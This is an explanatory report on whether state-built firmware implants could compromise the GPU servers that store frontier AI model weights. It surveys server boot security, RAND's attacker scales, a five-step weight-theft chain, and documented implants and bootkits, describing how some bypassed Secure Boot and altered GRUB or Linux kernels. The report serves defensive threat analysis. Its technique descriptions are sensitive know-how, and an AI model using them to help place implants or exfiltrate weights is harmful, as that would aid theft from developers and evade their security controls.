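# Can state firmware implants threaten the GPU servers that hold frontier model weights?

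## What GPU servers, firmware implants and model weights are

Firmware is software stored on a device's own chips that starts and controls its hardware. A firmware implant is malicious code hidden in firmware, where it survives reboots, a reinstalled operating system and a new disk. States have hidden such code in computers and network devices. UEFI is the firmware that starts a computer's main processors and hands control to the operating system. Most publicly known UEFI implants ran on Windows desktops and laptops.

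Frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, run on Linux servers full of graphics processors (GPUs). These servers also contain separate management computers and often chips that check the firmware. A thief would want the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both frontier models at the time. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The developer's usage limits and monitoring no longer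 apply to the copy.

### Inside an eight-GPU server

NVIDIA's detailed description of its DGX B300, a server with eight GPUs, covers most of what matters for firmware. The machine has two main trays. The motherboard tray carries two Intel Xeon processors and 2 terabytes of memory. These and the operating system, NVIDIA's edition of Ubuntu Linux, make up the host. The host boots from two 1.92-terabyte drives and caches data on eight more.

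UEFI has its own flash chip, separate from the server's drives. The chip typically holds a few tens of megabytes and also stores settings, such as whether Secure Boot (a check on startup software) is on. A UEFI implant can persist because wiping or replacing every drive leaves this chip unchanged.

The baseboard management controller, or BMC, is a small separate computer for remote administration. In the B300 it sits on its own replaceable module and has its own 1-gigabit network port. An administrator can use the BMC to access the server's keyboard and screen from another building, attach remote storage and install firmware, even with the host off. If fewer than three of the twelve power supplies work, the BMC is the only part that runs. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* warns that an attacker who takes over the BMC can gain lasting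 access that defenders find hard or impossible to detect.

The GPU tray holds the eight GPUs, each with 288 gigabytes of memory, and the switches that connect them. The tray also has its own management controller, the HMC, according to NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide*. Eight network cards on the same tray, each running at 800 gigabits per second, link the GPUs to those in other servers. Two additional cards, called BlueField-3s, are themselves small computers and carry storage and management traffic. GPUs and network cards can use direct memory access (DMA) to read or write host memory without going through the processor. A hardware filter, the IOMMU, limits which parts of memory each device may reach.

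Nearly all of these parts run firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* gives version numbers for 21 kinds of component, 15 of them outside the GPU tray and six on it. They include UEFI, the BMC, the network cards, the drives, the power supplies, the GPUs and the chips that act as a hardware root of trust, which check other firmware before it runs and are themselves assumed to be trustworthy. An attacker therefore has many places to hide code, but code in the BMC or UEFI is a greater threat than code in a power supply, because it can affect how the host starts and a power supply is far removed from the weights.

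Newer machines keep the same design. According to NVIDIA, the DGX Rubin NVL8 again has eight GPUs, 2.3 terabytes of GPU memory and two Xeons of the same model. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* states that the BlueField-4 card adds a second BMC to the server. Both BMCs connect to a management network that NVIDIA keeps separate from the compute and storage networks. The management network also connects to the switches, storage appliances and power equipment.

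Large developers can also buy whole racks that work as one machine. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 GPUs to 36 of the company's own processors. These use the Arm design, so an implant compiled for Intel processors would not run on them. The layers it would target are still there, though. NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists a BMC and Secure Boot support among the requirements for the Arm-based trays of the previous generation, the GB300.

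### From power-on to a running Linux system

When electricity reaches a B300, the BMC starts first. The light on the power button flashes once a second to show that the BMC is up and the host is still off. An administrator then switches on the host, by hand or through the BMC, and the processors begin to run UEFI. The phases that follow are those in NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), from the US National Security Agency:

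1. The security phase sets up the most basic hardware.
2. Pre-EFI initialization continues that work and starts Secure Boot's checks.
3. The driver phase brings up storage, graphics and networking.
4. Boot device selection picks the disk partition to start from.
5. The bootloader, a small program on that partition, runs.
6. The bootloader starts the kernel, the core of the operating system.

Secure Boot is a UEFI function that refuses to run startup software without a trusted signature. The firmware runs a program only if it matches an allow list stored on the machine and does not match a deny list stored there. The lists can identify a program by its signer's certificate or by a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file. Two sets of keys control who may change the lists. NSA notes that in fast startup modes, the firmware may skip these checks for programs that it runs often or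 that have not changed.

Firmware checks only the first program in the boot chain, and each program must then check the next. Ubuntu's *UEFI Secure Boot* describes this chain on the family of Linux that the B300 uses. The firmware checks a small program called shim, which carries Microsoft's signature. Shim checks the bootloader, GRUB, which carries the signature of Ubuntu's publisher, Canonical. GRUB checks the kernel, and the kernel checks any module, such as a driver, before loading it. Nothing validates the initrd, a bundle of files that the kernel unpacks early in startup.

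Measured boot runs alongside all this and blocks nothing. It records a hash of each startup component so that someone can notice a change later. Ubuntu's *Secure boot* describes the order for Ubuntu Core, an edition for embedded devices: the machine measures every component before loading it into memory. The record goes into the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip whose registers software cannot simply overwrite. Software can only extend them:

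new value = hash(old value, hash of the component)

Because every value depends on all the earlier ones, a program that starts late cannot remove the trace of one that started before it. In attestation, the TPM signs the final values and sends them to another machine, which compares them with the values it expects. NSA stresses that Secure Boot is a separate function. It enforces rules locally and cannot prove its state to an outsider, and a working TPM does not mean that Secure Boot is on. Someone has to turn on both Secure Boot and attestation, and someone also has to check the attestation results.

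Both mechanisms are vulnerable early in boot. The code that carries out Secure Boot's checks is part of the UEFI firmware, so an implant that gets into the early boot phases can alter that code. Measurements are likewise unreliable if the code that takes the first one is malicious. Chips that check the firmware before the processors run it are designed to prevent this.

### What persistence gives an attacker, and what it leaves undone

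A bootkit is malware that runs during startup, before the operating system. Some bootkits sit on the disk, where reinstalling the system can remove them. A firmware implant is harder to remove. Like a bootkit, it runs before any security software has loaded and can tamper with whatever loads next.

For an intelligence service that plans in years, this is worth a good deal. A foothold that took months to win does not vanish when the operator rebuilds a server, as operators of large clusters do routinely. RAND cites earlier research according to which most advanced state-backed intrusions persist for years before anyone discovers them. It also cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of implants, physical and digital. (That figure covers implants of every kind, so it indicates appetite for lasting access more than any preference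 for firmware.)

Before an implant can persist in a server, someone must write it to the chip, which takes administrator rights on the host, control of the BMC, physical access or access to the supply chain. Persistence also does not guarantee control once Linux is running. As Ubuntu's guide explains, the kernel shuts down the firmware's boot services when it takes over. A UEFI implant therefore has to alter the kernel as it loads, leave a program in Linux, or rely on firmware that keeps running alongside the operating system, as the BMC's does. An implant can also persist for years in a server that never holds the weights.

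### How large a set of weights is

The size of the target follows from one multiplication:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one of the model's learned numbers. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 10¹² bytes, or about one terabyte, at one byte per parameter. It takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and 500 gigabytes in a more compressed format that uses half a byte. The B300's GPUs have 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, so a single server can hold the whole one-terabyte copy while it runs the model. Operators spread the weights over several servers for larger models or for speed, and an implant in one of those servers would have access to only part of the weights.

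The flash chip that holds a hidden implant is tens of thousands of times too small to store the weights, so an attacker would have to move them out over a network or on a physical device. A terabyte would take about two and a quarter hours to transfer over the BMC's 1-gigabit port at full speed. It would take ten seconds over one of the 800-gigabit cards, if the traffic had a route out. RAND considers the weights' size an advantage for defenders because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or prevent than the theft of a short document.

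### RAND's scales for attackers and defences

The term "state attacker" covers everything from routine intrusions to national-priority operations, so RAND sorted operations into five operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5) and defined a security level (SL1 to SL5) to defend against each. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints both scales unchanged. The figures are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

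| Attacker category | People | Time | Budget | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1 can likely thwart them |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 can likely thwart most |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Several months | $1 million | SL3 can likely thwart them |
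| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | SL4 can likely thwart most |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5 could plausibly thwart most |

The leading cyber nations can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations, which can also draw on access and infrastructure that the state has built up over decades. The definition of SL5 is also weaker than those of the lower levels. Up to SL4, the defence "can likely" succeed, whereas an SL5 system is one for which that claim could plausibly be made. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was then impossible to achieve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, assumes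 the same kind of attacker and aims to make SL5 achievable for developers by 2028 or 2029.

These scales rest on judgement. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. There is some reason to favour the more pessimistic view, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. The categories are still useful for firmware because using them means specifying which attacker a claim is about, and a technique that is far too expensive for a criminal gang may be a routine expense for an OC5 operation.

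### The five steps

RAND lists 38 techniques for stealing weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a real campaign chains several together. A firmware implant is only one part of such a campaign. To steal weights with it, an attacker has to complete five steps. The chance of success is the chance of completing the first step multiplied by the chance of completing each later step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. If every step had an 80 percent chance, the operation would succeed about one time in three. In practice, a single foothold may serve several steps, and a patient state can try again.

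1. **Place.** The attacker gets malicious code into the firmware of a server that handles the weights, or will handle them later.
2. **Persist.** The code survives reboots, integrity checks and firmware updates. NVIDIA's August 2026 package for the B300, for instance, replaced GPU tray firmware with a version that fixed security flaws.
3. **Control the host.** From the firmware, the attacker gains power over the running Linux system or its memory.
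4. **Read.** The attacker obtains the weights in usable form, from storage, host memory or GPU memory. Encryption may stand in the way, as may confidential computing, which uses hardware isolation to hide data in use even from the machine's own administrator.
5. **Remove.** The attacker moves something like a terabyte out of the data centre before anyone notices and stops it.

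## Firmware implants attributed to states, and what they ran on

The publicly known cases of firmware implants by states, or by attackers with similar resources, come from leaked documents, security companies and government investigations. These cases are good evidence of what such attackers can do, but poor evidence of how often they use firmware implants.

The best-known examples are four UEFI implants for Windows. The security company ESET reported LoJax in 2018 and attributed it to Sednit, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. Kaspersky, another security company, reported MosaicRegressor in 2020 and MoonBounce and CosmicStrand in 2022. It linked MoonBounce to APT41, a Chinese hacking group, and suspected that Chinese speakers were behind the other two. All four implants were stored on the UEFI flash chip and started further malware inside Windows, so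 none would have worked unchanged on a Linux server.

### NSA implants for Dell and HP servers

In December 2013 the German news magazine *Der Spiegel* published a catalogue of spying tools from Tailored Access Operations, then the NSA's hacking division. The entries date from about 2008. *DEITYBOUNCE*, by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2014), reprints the entry for the Dell server implant of that name. The implant worked on four PowerEdge models with any of six versions of the BIOS, the older startup firmware that UEFI has replaced. It supported Windows 2000, 2003 and XP.

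DEITYBOUNCE used System Management Mode, a processor mode in which firmware code runs hidden from the operating system. While Windows loaded, the implant periodically took control and installed a second program. The operator could choose how often this happened, and an implant that acts on one startup in fifty is harder to detect than one that acts every time. NSA staff could rewrite the BIOS remotely or while the server was being shipped to the buyer. During shipping, someone without technical training could do it with a USB stick. The catalogue lists the implant as deployed, at a unit cost of $0. Dell replied that it does not work with any government to make its products vulnerable. That may well be true, since an agency can study a server's firmware without the manufacturer's help.

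The HP entry describes a more elaborate tool. According to Schneier's *IRONCHEF* (2014), it combined a BIOS implant in the ProLiant DL380 G5 with a radio device that NSA staff installed inside the intercepted server. The two communicated over a simple bus that links chips on the motherboard. If the owner removed the NSA's spying software, an operator at a listening post could regain access by radio, find out why the software was gone and reinstall it, even if the server was disconnected from the internet. The catalogue lists IRONCHEF as ready for delivery, not as deployed, and names no operating system.

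The NSA catalogue entry most relevant to Linux servers is SWAP, which Schneier's *SWAP* (2014) reprints. SWAP paired a BIOS implant with a reserved area of the hard drive that the operating system does not normally use. It supported Linux, FreeBSD and Solaris as well as Windows, and the catalogue lists it as deployed. The entry names the file systems it could handle, including ext2 and ext3, then the usual ones on Linux, which suggests that the implant wrote a second program into the operating system's files. The NSA had a BIOS implant for Linux by about 2008, whereas the first publicly known UEFI bootkit for Linux, a student project called Bootkitty, appeared in 2024.

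All this rests on the NSA's product descriptions, which may overstate what the products could do, but independent evidence supports the descriptions' authenticity. *JETPLOW* (Schneier, 2014) reprints an entry for a firmware implant that altered the operating system of Cisco's PIX and ASA firewalls as they started. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers tried to auction stolen hacking tools. Cisco examined the sample files, most of them from 2013 or earlier, and found a reference to JETPLOW in them.

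### iLOBleed and the faked updates

The baseboard management controller in HP servers is called iLO (Integrated Lights-Out). On 28 December 2021 Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, reported malware in iLO firmware and named it iLOBleed. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021), Amnpardaz had investigated several incidents since 2020 in which attackers disguised the malware as one of iLO's own modules and used it to wipe the servers' disks. They set the wiping to repeat at intervals, so an administrator who rebuilt a server would lose the data again.

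When an administrator tried to install new iLO firmware, the malware also blocked the installation while displaying the normal progress and success messages. According to SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers*, it even extracted the new version number and showed it in the web console and elsewhere. The login page could reveal the deception, because HP had redesigned it between versions. *The iLOBleed Implant*, published by Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, describes an infected controller that displayed version number 2.55 on the old login page of version 2.30. On any server, an apparently successful update doesn't prove that the machine is clean if the infected component installs the update and reports the result.

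How the attackers got in remains unclear. Amnpardaz noted that malware can reach iLO through its dedicated network port or from the server's operating system, if the attacker has administrator rights there. Unplugging the management cable blocks only the network route.

Amnpardaz and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), the company that now makes the servers, disagreed about which machines were at risk. In its advisory HPE (2022) stated that the flaw affected only iLO 4, that it had supplied a fix in 2017, and that iLO 2, 3 and 5 were safe. A user from Amnpardaz answered on HPE's customer forum, in the thread *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022). The company had seen attacks on fully patched servers from the G7 to the G10 generation, the user wrote, although it had found the persistent malware itself only in iLO 4, which G8 and G9 servers use. The fix did not guarantee safety, for two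 reasons:

- On a server that already had the implant, the malware would fake the installation of the fix.
- On a clean, patched server, an attacker could install an older vulnerable version, add the implant and then restore the newer version number.

G10 servers, which use iLO 5, have a setting that prevents such downgrades, but HPE shipped them with it off.

HPE and Amnpardaz could both be right, because HPE was describing which versions contain the flaw and Amnpardaz was describing how an attacker could reinstall one. Amnpardaz has the better case in practice, since the 2017 fix protects a server only if the server was clean beforehand and cannot be downgraded. Amnpardaz's claim about G10 servers has less support. Eclypsium agrees that downgrades can expose them, and *HPE iLO5 Firmware Security* (2021), a conference talk, lists a 2018 bypass of iLO 5's startup check. An implant on a G10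 server is therefore plausible, but Amnpardaz did not report finding one.

The evidence attributing iLOBleed to a state is weak. Amnpardaz argued that a well-resourced group must have made it because the work was so costly, but named nobody. SecurityWeek recalled that many suspect the United States and Israel of earlier cyberattacks on Iran, which suggests a motive at most. Amnpardaz also thought that using such an expensive tool to wipe disks was a blunder, since the damage drew attention to it. Even so, iLOBleed is the case closest to a GPU server's hardware, because it ran on a management controller and every GPU server has one. Attackers were still targeting these controllers in 2025, when they exploited CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in management software used by several server makers.

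### RayInitiator and FIRESTARTER on Cisco firewalls

Cisco's ASA firewalls run Linux on ordinary 64-bit PC processors, which makes attacks on them more relevant to GPU servers than the word "firewall" suggests. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) analysed one such attack with Cisco and US agencies. NCSC's *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025) describes a bootkit, RayInitiator, that survived both reboots and firmware upgrades. Its stages each altered the next program to run:

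1. The attackers wrote a changed version of GRUB, the bootloader, to the firewall's flash storage.
2. As GRUB loaded Cisco's firmware, the added code changed the program that starts Linux.
3. Once the Linux kernel was in memory, the code located it, despite a defence in some versions that loads the kernel at a random address. It then copied itself into the kernel and redirected one of the kernel's functions.
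4. Cisco's main firewall program called that function while starting up. This gave the implant control inside the program, where it changed the handling of requests to the virtual private network (VPN), the service through which staff log in remotely.
5. The attackers sent what looked like a VPN login with a certificate. It carried identifiers specific to that victim and a second piece of malware, LINE VIPER, which the implant loaded into memory.

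The early stages restored the original instructions after use, which left fewer traces. LINE VIPER could then record network traffic, let the attackers' devices bypass the VPN's login checks, copy administrators' commands and suppress selected log messages.

RayInitiator is a documented case of startup code taking control of a running Linux kernel and a program on top of it. An attacker would need to do the same to control a GPU server's host from UEFI. But the firewall was an easier target because it is a closed product whose kernel Cisco chooses, and the samples that NCSC analysed targeted only two firmware versions. A cluster operator can choose and change its own kernel, and each change may break code that searches for a particular pattern in memory.

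The attackers broke into fully patched firewalls through flaws that Cisco did not yet know about. Cisco (2025) reports that government agencies brought it into the investigation in May 2025. It found altered startup code only on ASA 5500-X models that predate its Secure Boot and Trust Anchor technologies, which together verify startup software using a check anchored in hardware. NCSC likewise observed RayInitiator only on models that did not cryptographically check early startup software. Cisco linked the attack with high confidence to the group behind ArcaneDoor, a 2024 spying campaign against firewalls. Cisco Talos, the company's threat research arm, tracks the group as UAT-4356 and regards the campaign as state-sponsored.

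In April 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) and NCSC published an analysis of FIRESTARTER, a backdoor the same group had used on newer machines. CyberScoop reported that CISA found it on a federal agency's Firepower firewall after noticing suspicious connections. Cisco (2026) lists seven affected series of Firepower and Secure Firewall devices. The company had earlier said that all models in both lines have Secure Boot and Trust Anchors.

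FIRESTARTER is an ordinary Linux program and does not change the firmware. According to Eclypsium (2026), when the device begins to shut down, the program saves a copy of itself in a folder that survives reboots and adds a few lines to a configuration file that the device executes at every start. At the next start, those lines restore the program and run it. A firmware update does not remove it, because the update does not overwrite the part of the disk that holds the configuration file.

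Unplugging the device removes FIRESTARTER but a normal restart does not, probably because a sudden loss of power stops the program before it can save itself. If the device has two power supplies, both must be unplugged. Cisco prefers a complete reinstallation, since cutting the power can corrupt the disk. In March 2026, months after the agency had patched the flaws that first let the attackers in, they used FIRESTARTER to put LINE VIPER back on its firewall.

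### Whether the implants needed unverified startup code

| Case | Device | Operating system | Entry route | Where it persisted | Attribution to a state | Startup code verified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEITYBOUNCE | Dell PowerEdge servers | Windows 2000, 2003, XP | Remote access or intercepted shipment | BIOS | Strong: leaked NSA document | Not stated; unlikely |
| IRONCHEF | HP ProLiant DL380 G5 server | Not stated | Intercepted shipment | BIOS, with a radio device | Strong: leaked NSA document | Not stated; unlikely |
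| SWAP | Models not stated | Windows, Linux, FreeBSD, Solaris | Remote access or intercepted shipment | BIOS and a reserved disk area | Strong: leaked NSA document | Not stated; unlikely |
| iLOBleed | HP servers with iLO 4 | iLO's own, separate from the host's | Unknown | Management controller firmware | Weak: no state named | No hardware root of trust |
| RayInitiator | Older Cisco ASA 5500-X firewalls | Linux | Unknown flaws in the VPN service | Bootloader in flash storage | Moderate: state-sponsored group, country not named | No |
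| FIRESTARTER | Cisco Firepower and Secure Firewall devices | Linux | The same flaws | Startup configuration file | Moderate: same group | Yes, but not the configuration file |

No case in the table involves altered firmware on a machine known to use hardware to check that firmware. For the three NSA tools, this is partly a guess based on their age. Their entries date from about three years before the UEFI standard gained Secure Boot, and NIST, the US standards institute, did not issue its guidelines on protecting server BIOS until 2014.

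The pattern is weaker evidence that firmware verification works than it looks. Few machines verified their firmware in those years, so almost any implant would have run on one that did not. The sample is also skewed towards implants that somebody found. Owners have less reason to examine a machine that passes its checks, so an implant that defeated those checks might well stay unknown.

Cisco's firewalls allow a fairer comparison of models with and without Secure Boot, because one group attacked several models through the same flaws. As of November 2025, the comparison was inconclusive. Cisco had seen no altered startup code on models with Secure Boot, but it had seen no successful break-ins on them either, so Secure Boot might never have been tested. FIRESTARTER later showed that the group did get into models with Secure Boot, where investigators found persistence in a configuration file.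 None of the affected models were among those that carried RayInitiator.

The simplest explanation is that verified startup code forced the attackers to move from the firmware to the nearest unverified location. But the newer firewalls also have a different base operating system, and its configuration file may have been an easier option. Either way, the attackers could still persist despite verification. A GPU server running Ubuntu has a similar gap because its initrd is not checked.

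### What the lack of a known GPU-cluster implant shows

None of these cases involved a GPU cluster. How reassuring that is depends on the probability *d* that the public would have learned of an implant on one, if it existed. Without an implant there is nothing to find, so silence is certain (leaving false alarms aside). With an implant, the probability of silence is 1 − *d*. Bayes' rule then gives:

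odds that an implant exists, after silence = odds before × (1 − *d*)

The starting probabilities below are only illustrations.

| Chance of public detection, *d* | Odds multiplied by | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 19% | 49% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 5% | 17% |

If *d* is 0.05, the absence of reported cases is almost worthless as evidence, but at 0.8 it should change most people's minds. The conclusion therefore depends on *d*, which the known cases suggest is low for a careful operation.

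A leak exposed DEITYBOUNCE about five years after its catalogue entry. Investigators discovered iLOBleed during attacks that destroyed data, when they noticed an outdated login page. FIRESTARTER produced suspicious network connections. An implant that stays dormant in a server gives investigators none of these clues. RayInitiator and LINE VIPER also differed from victim to victim, so NCSC did not publish file fingerprints, which other owners would usually use to check their own machines.

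The white paper *How Many Million BIOSes Would You Like To Infect* describes a vicious circle that keeps *d* low, in which nobody looked for BIOS malware because there were no known cases, and nobody detected any because nobody was looking. Security companies have looked harder since the UEFI discoveries that began in 2018, but mainly on the Windows machines where their products run.

States also use these tools sparingly. In 2015 Kaspersky described the Equation Group, which many researchers link to the NSA and which could rewrite hard drive firmware. Only five of the 500 victims Kaspersky had found had the module for this, according to a press report reposted on a FreeBSD mailing list. One of Kaspersky's research directors believed the group kept it for valuable computers with encrypted disks and no internet connection. *Drive Firmware Security*, by trulycrisp, dates the earlier of the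 two known versions of the installer to June 2010, so it went about five years without public exposure. Even then, Kaspersky documented only the installers, not the firmware implants themselves. Defenders have few chances to discover a tool used on one victim in a hundred, and a state might save such a tool for a target like a frontier developer's cluster.

An implant must be disclosed as well as found to count as publicly detected. If an owner has a 40 percent chance of finding one, and one find in four becomes public, *d* is 0.1. RAND's experts described such secrecy around top-tier attacks, and a company that found an implant in its cluster might tell only its government. Cisco's experience shows that an honest report of "none seen" can be weak evidence that there were none. In November 2025 its public notice still said it had observed no compromise of models with Secure Boot. According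 to its later advisory, the FIRESTARTER intrusions began before customers installed the September 2025 fixes, so some of those models were very probably compromised already.

Both time and scale increase *d*. A 5 percent chance of public detection each year adds up to about 23 percent over five years, although the newest GPU servers have not been running that long. If a state had placed 50 implants, each with an independent 5 percent chance of public detection, the chance that all of them stayed secret would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. The true chance could be higher, because a single blind spot could hide them all. Still, the absence of public detections is much stronger evidence against a large campaign across many clusters than against one implant in one well-chosen server.

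## Moving a UEFI implant from Windows laptops to Linux servers

An attacker with a working UEFI implant for Windows can reuse much of the part that runs inside the firmware. UEFI is a common standard, and much laptop and server firmware derives from the same open-source code, EDK II. The attacker must rebuild the part that takes over the operating system, because it has to recognise and alter particular programs that run at startup, and Linux uses different ones.

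### The Windows and Linux startup chains

On Windows, the firmware starts a boot manager, which starts a loader, which starts the kernel. Matrosov and Pagani (2026), in *Broken Trust*, a talk from the firmware security company Binarly, describe how a bootkit called redlotus-rs follows this chain:

1. Malicious code in UEFI loads the boot manager into memory and alters it there.
2. When the boot manager starts the loader, the added code alters the loader too and reserves memory for a malicious driver.
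3. Just before the kernel starts, the code changes a legitimate driver so that the malicious one runs.
4. The malicious driver takes control inside the kernel, and Windows finishes starting as usual.

As their last step, implants such as LoJax and MoonBounce started an ordinary Windows program. *Shade BIOS* (Matsuo, 2025) explains why this step is common. The firmware's network and disk drivers disappear when the operating system takes over, so an implant that worked alone would need its own driver for each device. An ordinary program can use the drivers in Windows.

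The Linux chain has the same general shape, but the attacker has to alter different programs:

| Stage | Windows | Ubuntu Linux | What the attacker has to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | Boot manager | Shim | Little: both are UEFI programs in the same file format |
| Second program | Windows loader | GRUB | The code that alters it, including a way past GRUB's signature checks |
| Kernel | Microsoft's builds | Many builds from distributors and operators, compressed on disk | The method of finding the right functions after the kernel unpacks |
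| First foothold outside the kernel | A Windows program or service | Init, the first process | The final program and the way it starts |

The kernel stage is the hardest part of the implant to move to Linux. Linux distributors and large operators compile their own kernels with different options, so the same function can be in a different place in each. According to Matsuo, existing implants find the functions they need by searching memory for known byte patterns, and they break when an operating system update changes those patterns.

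The Linux kernel is easier to tamper with in one respect, because standard Ubuntu has no counterpart to PatchGuard, the Windows feature that regularly checks the kernel for tampering. An attacker who finds the right place to modify in a Linux kernel therefore has fewer defences to disable.

### Bootkitty

In November 2024 someone uploaded an unknown UEFI program to VirusTotal, a website that scans files for malware. ESET (2024) analysed it and described it as the first UEFI bootkit for Linux. Its creators had named it Bootkitty. The idea was older: Eclypsium's *The Threat of Linux Bootkits* mentions Dreamboot, a concept from 2013 that others could have adapted to Linux. Bootkitty covered the whole chain:

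1. Shim starts Bootkitty in place of GRUB. If Secure Boot is on, Bootkitty changes two firmware functions so that they approve every file.
2. Bootkitty loads the real GRUB, disables its signature checks and adds code at the point where GRUB starts the kernel.
3. The added code waits until the kernel has unpacked in memory and alters it before it runs.
4. One alteration makes the kernel's signature check on modules always succeed, so the kernel will load a malicious driver.
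5. Another changes the settings with which the kernel starts init, so that init loads the attacker's code along with its own.

Bootkitty worked on only a few Ubuntu versions because its byte patterns matched few releases of GRUB and the kernel. It also wrote its changes to fixed positions in the kernel without checking the version, so on the wrong kernel it could overwrite unrelated code and crash the machine. It was easy to notice because it replaced the kernel's version text with its own label and left the altered init settings in the system log.

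ESET found no sign that anyone had used Bootkitty in an attack. In December 2024, students in Best of the Best, a South Korean security training programme, told ESET that they had built Bootkitty to raise awareness and that samples had leaked before a planned talk. The team, Lee, Kwon and colleagues from six South Korean universities and the country's defence ministry, published its own paper, *BootKitty*, in August 2025.

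The sample was signed with its creators' own certificate. With Secure Boot on, shim would not run it unless that certificate was among the Machine Owner Keys, which are certificates that a computer's owner can add so that shim accepts the owner's software. But Binarly found that Bootkitty's code could add the certificate without the owner's involvement. According to SecurityWeek's *Prototype UEFI Bootkit is South Korean University Project; LogoFAIL Exploit Discovered*, this worked on some models from Lenovo, Acer, HP and Fujitsu.

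The method used LogoFAIL, flaws in the code that displays the maker's logo at startup. Many makers let owners replace the logo, so the firmware has to read images supplied by others. When Binarly's researchers fed malformed images to this code, it crashed within seconds. An attacker with administrator rights stores a malformed image on the disk partition that the firmware reads at startup, then restarts the machine. The image overflows the memory set aside for it, and the attacker's code runs in the driver phase, before shim starts. In Bootkitty's case, that code adds the certificate, so shim accepts the bootkit from then on, even though Secure Boot stays on.

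Secure Boot therefore stopped Bootkitty only on machines without an exploitable LogoFAIL flaw. Bootkitty sits on the disk, so it is not strictly a firmware implant, and ESET could disable it by moving the real GRUB file back to its usual place. The certificate is in the firmware's stored settings and could survive a disk replacement, but it cannot run code by itself. An implant in the UEFI flash chip could make the same changes to GRUB and the kernel without a certificate, because it could also alter Secure Boot's checks.

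Lee and colleagues tested the Linux version on one Ubuntu kernel and one laptop, a Lenovo IdeaPad Slim 3. Several of their choices would fail on a GPU server:

- They started the infection with a USB device that posed as a keyboard, which required physical access.
- They gained administrator rights through known flaws, some of them in printing software, which a GPU server has little reason to run.
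- The last stage waited for a graphical login screen, which most servers lack.

None of this would delay a state for long. An attacker who already had administrator rights could install Bootkitty remotely, according to its authors, and changing the event that triggers the last stage would take little work. The Linux version has about 1,700 lines of code, compared with about 7,900 for the Windows version, although the team had more published work to build on for Windows. A student team did this for a laptop it had chosen, so a standard state operation (OC4), with a hundred specialists and a year, could very probably do it for a server model it had bought for testing.

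### What has appeared since Bootkitty

UEFI bootkits used in publicly known attacks still mostly run on Windows. Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (October 2026) describes a Windows bootkit similar to BlackLotus, which in 2023 became the first bootkit known to bypass Secure Boot on up-to-date machines. *What the BlackX bootkit means for patched Windows PCs* (Owen, 2026) summarises press reports that spies used BlackX in early 2026 and that every victim had a fully patched version of Windows. BlackX exploits Baton Drop, a flaw from 2022. Installing Microsoft's patch does not block the old vulnerable boot files, so an administrator has to block them separately. The closest Linux case from a real attack is RayInitiator, which altered GRUB and the kernel on Cisco firewalls.

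Linux machines have the same problem with old files that remain trusted. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) identified 11 old versions of shim that still carried a valid Microsoft signature. An attacker can copy one of them to a machine together with an old, flawed GRUB that the shim accepts. ESET demonstrated this with a shim from Oracle Linux and a GRUB flaw known since 2015. In June 2026 Microsoft added the 11 shims to the deny list, which protects only machines that have installed the new list. Microsoft's certificate for such programs expired the same month, but Secure Boot ignores expiry dates. Nobody knows how many similar shims remain, since shims had no public review process before 2017.

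The trusted software includes much more than shims. Pagani and Vasilenko (2025) report in *Signed and Dangerous* that a modern machine typically trusts about 1,500 signed UEFI modules, and some trust more than 4,000. The modules they examined included 30 UEFI shells, command-line tools that run before the operating system starts.

Linux servers are more exposed to this problem than the best-protected Windows laptops. Microsoft's "Secured-core" PCs should come with trust in third-party UEFI programs switched off, but an Ubuntu server normally needs that trust because shim is a third-party program. A cluster operator could block all the forgotten shims at once by replacing Microsoft's certificates with its own and signing its own boot software. The operator would then have to protect its signing key and re-sign the software at every update.

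Similar flaws exist in server firmware. A September 2026 notice from CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, lists Cisco's UCS servers and American Megatrends, a large supplier of UEFI firmware, as affected by flaws in a UEFI shell (Sarvepalli, 2026). According to Cisco, the shell on its servers allowed commands that write to memory even with Secure Boot on. An attacker with a valid user account or physical access could use these commands to run unauthorised software at startup.

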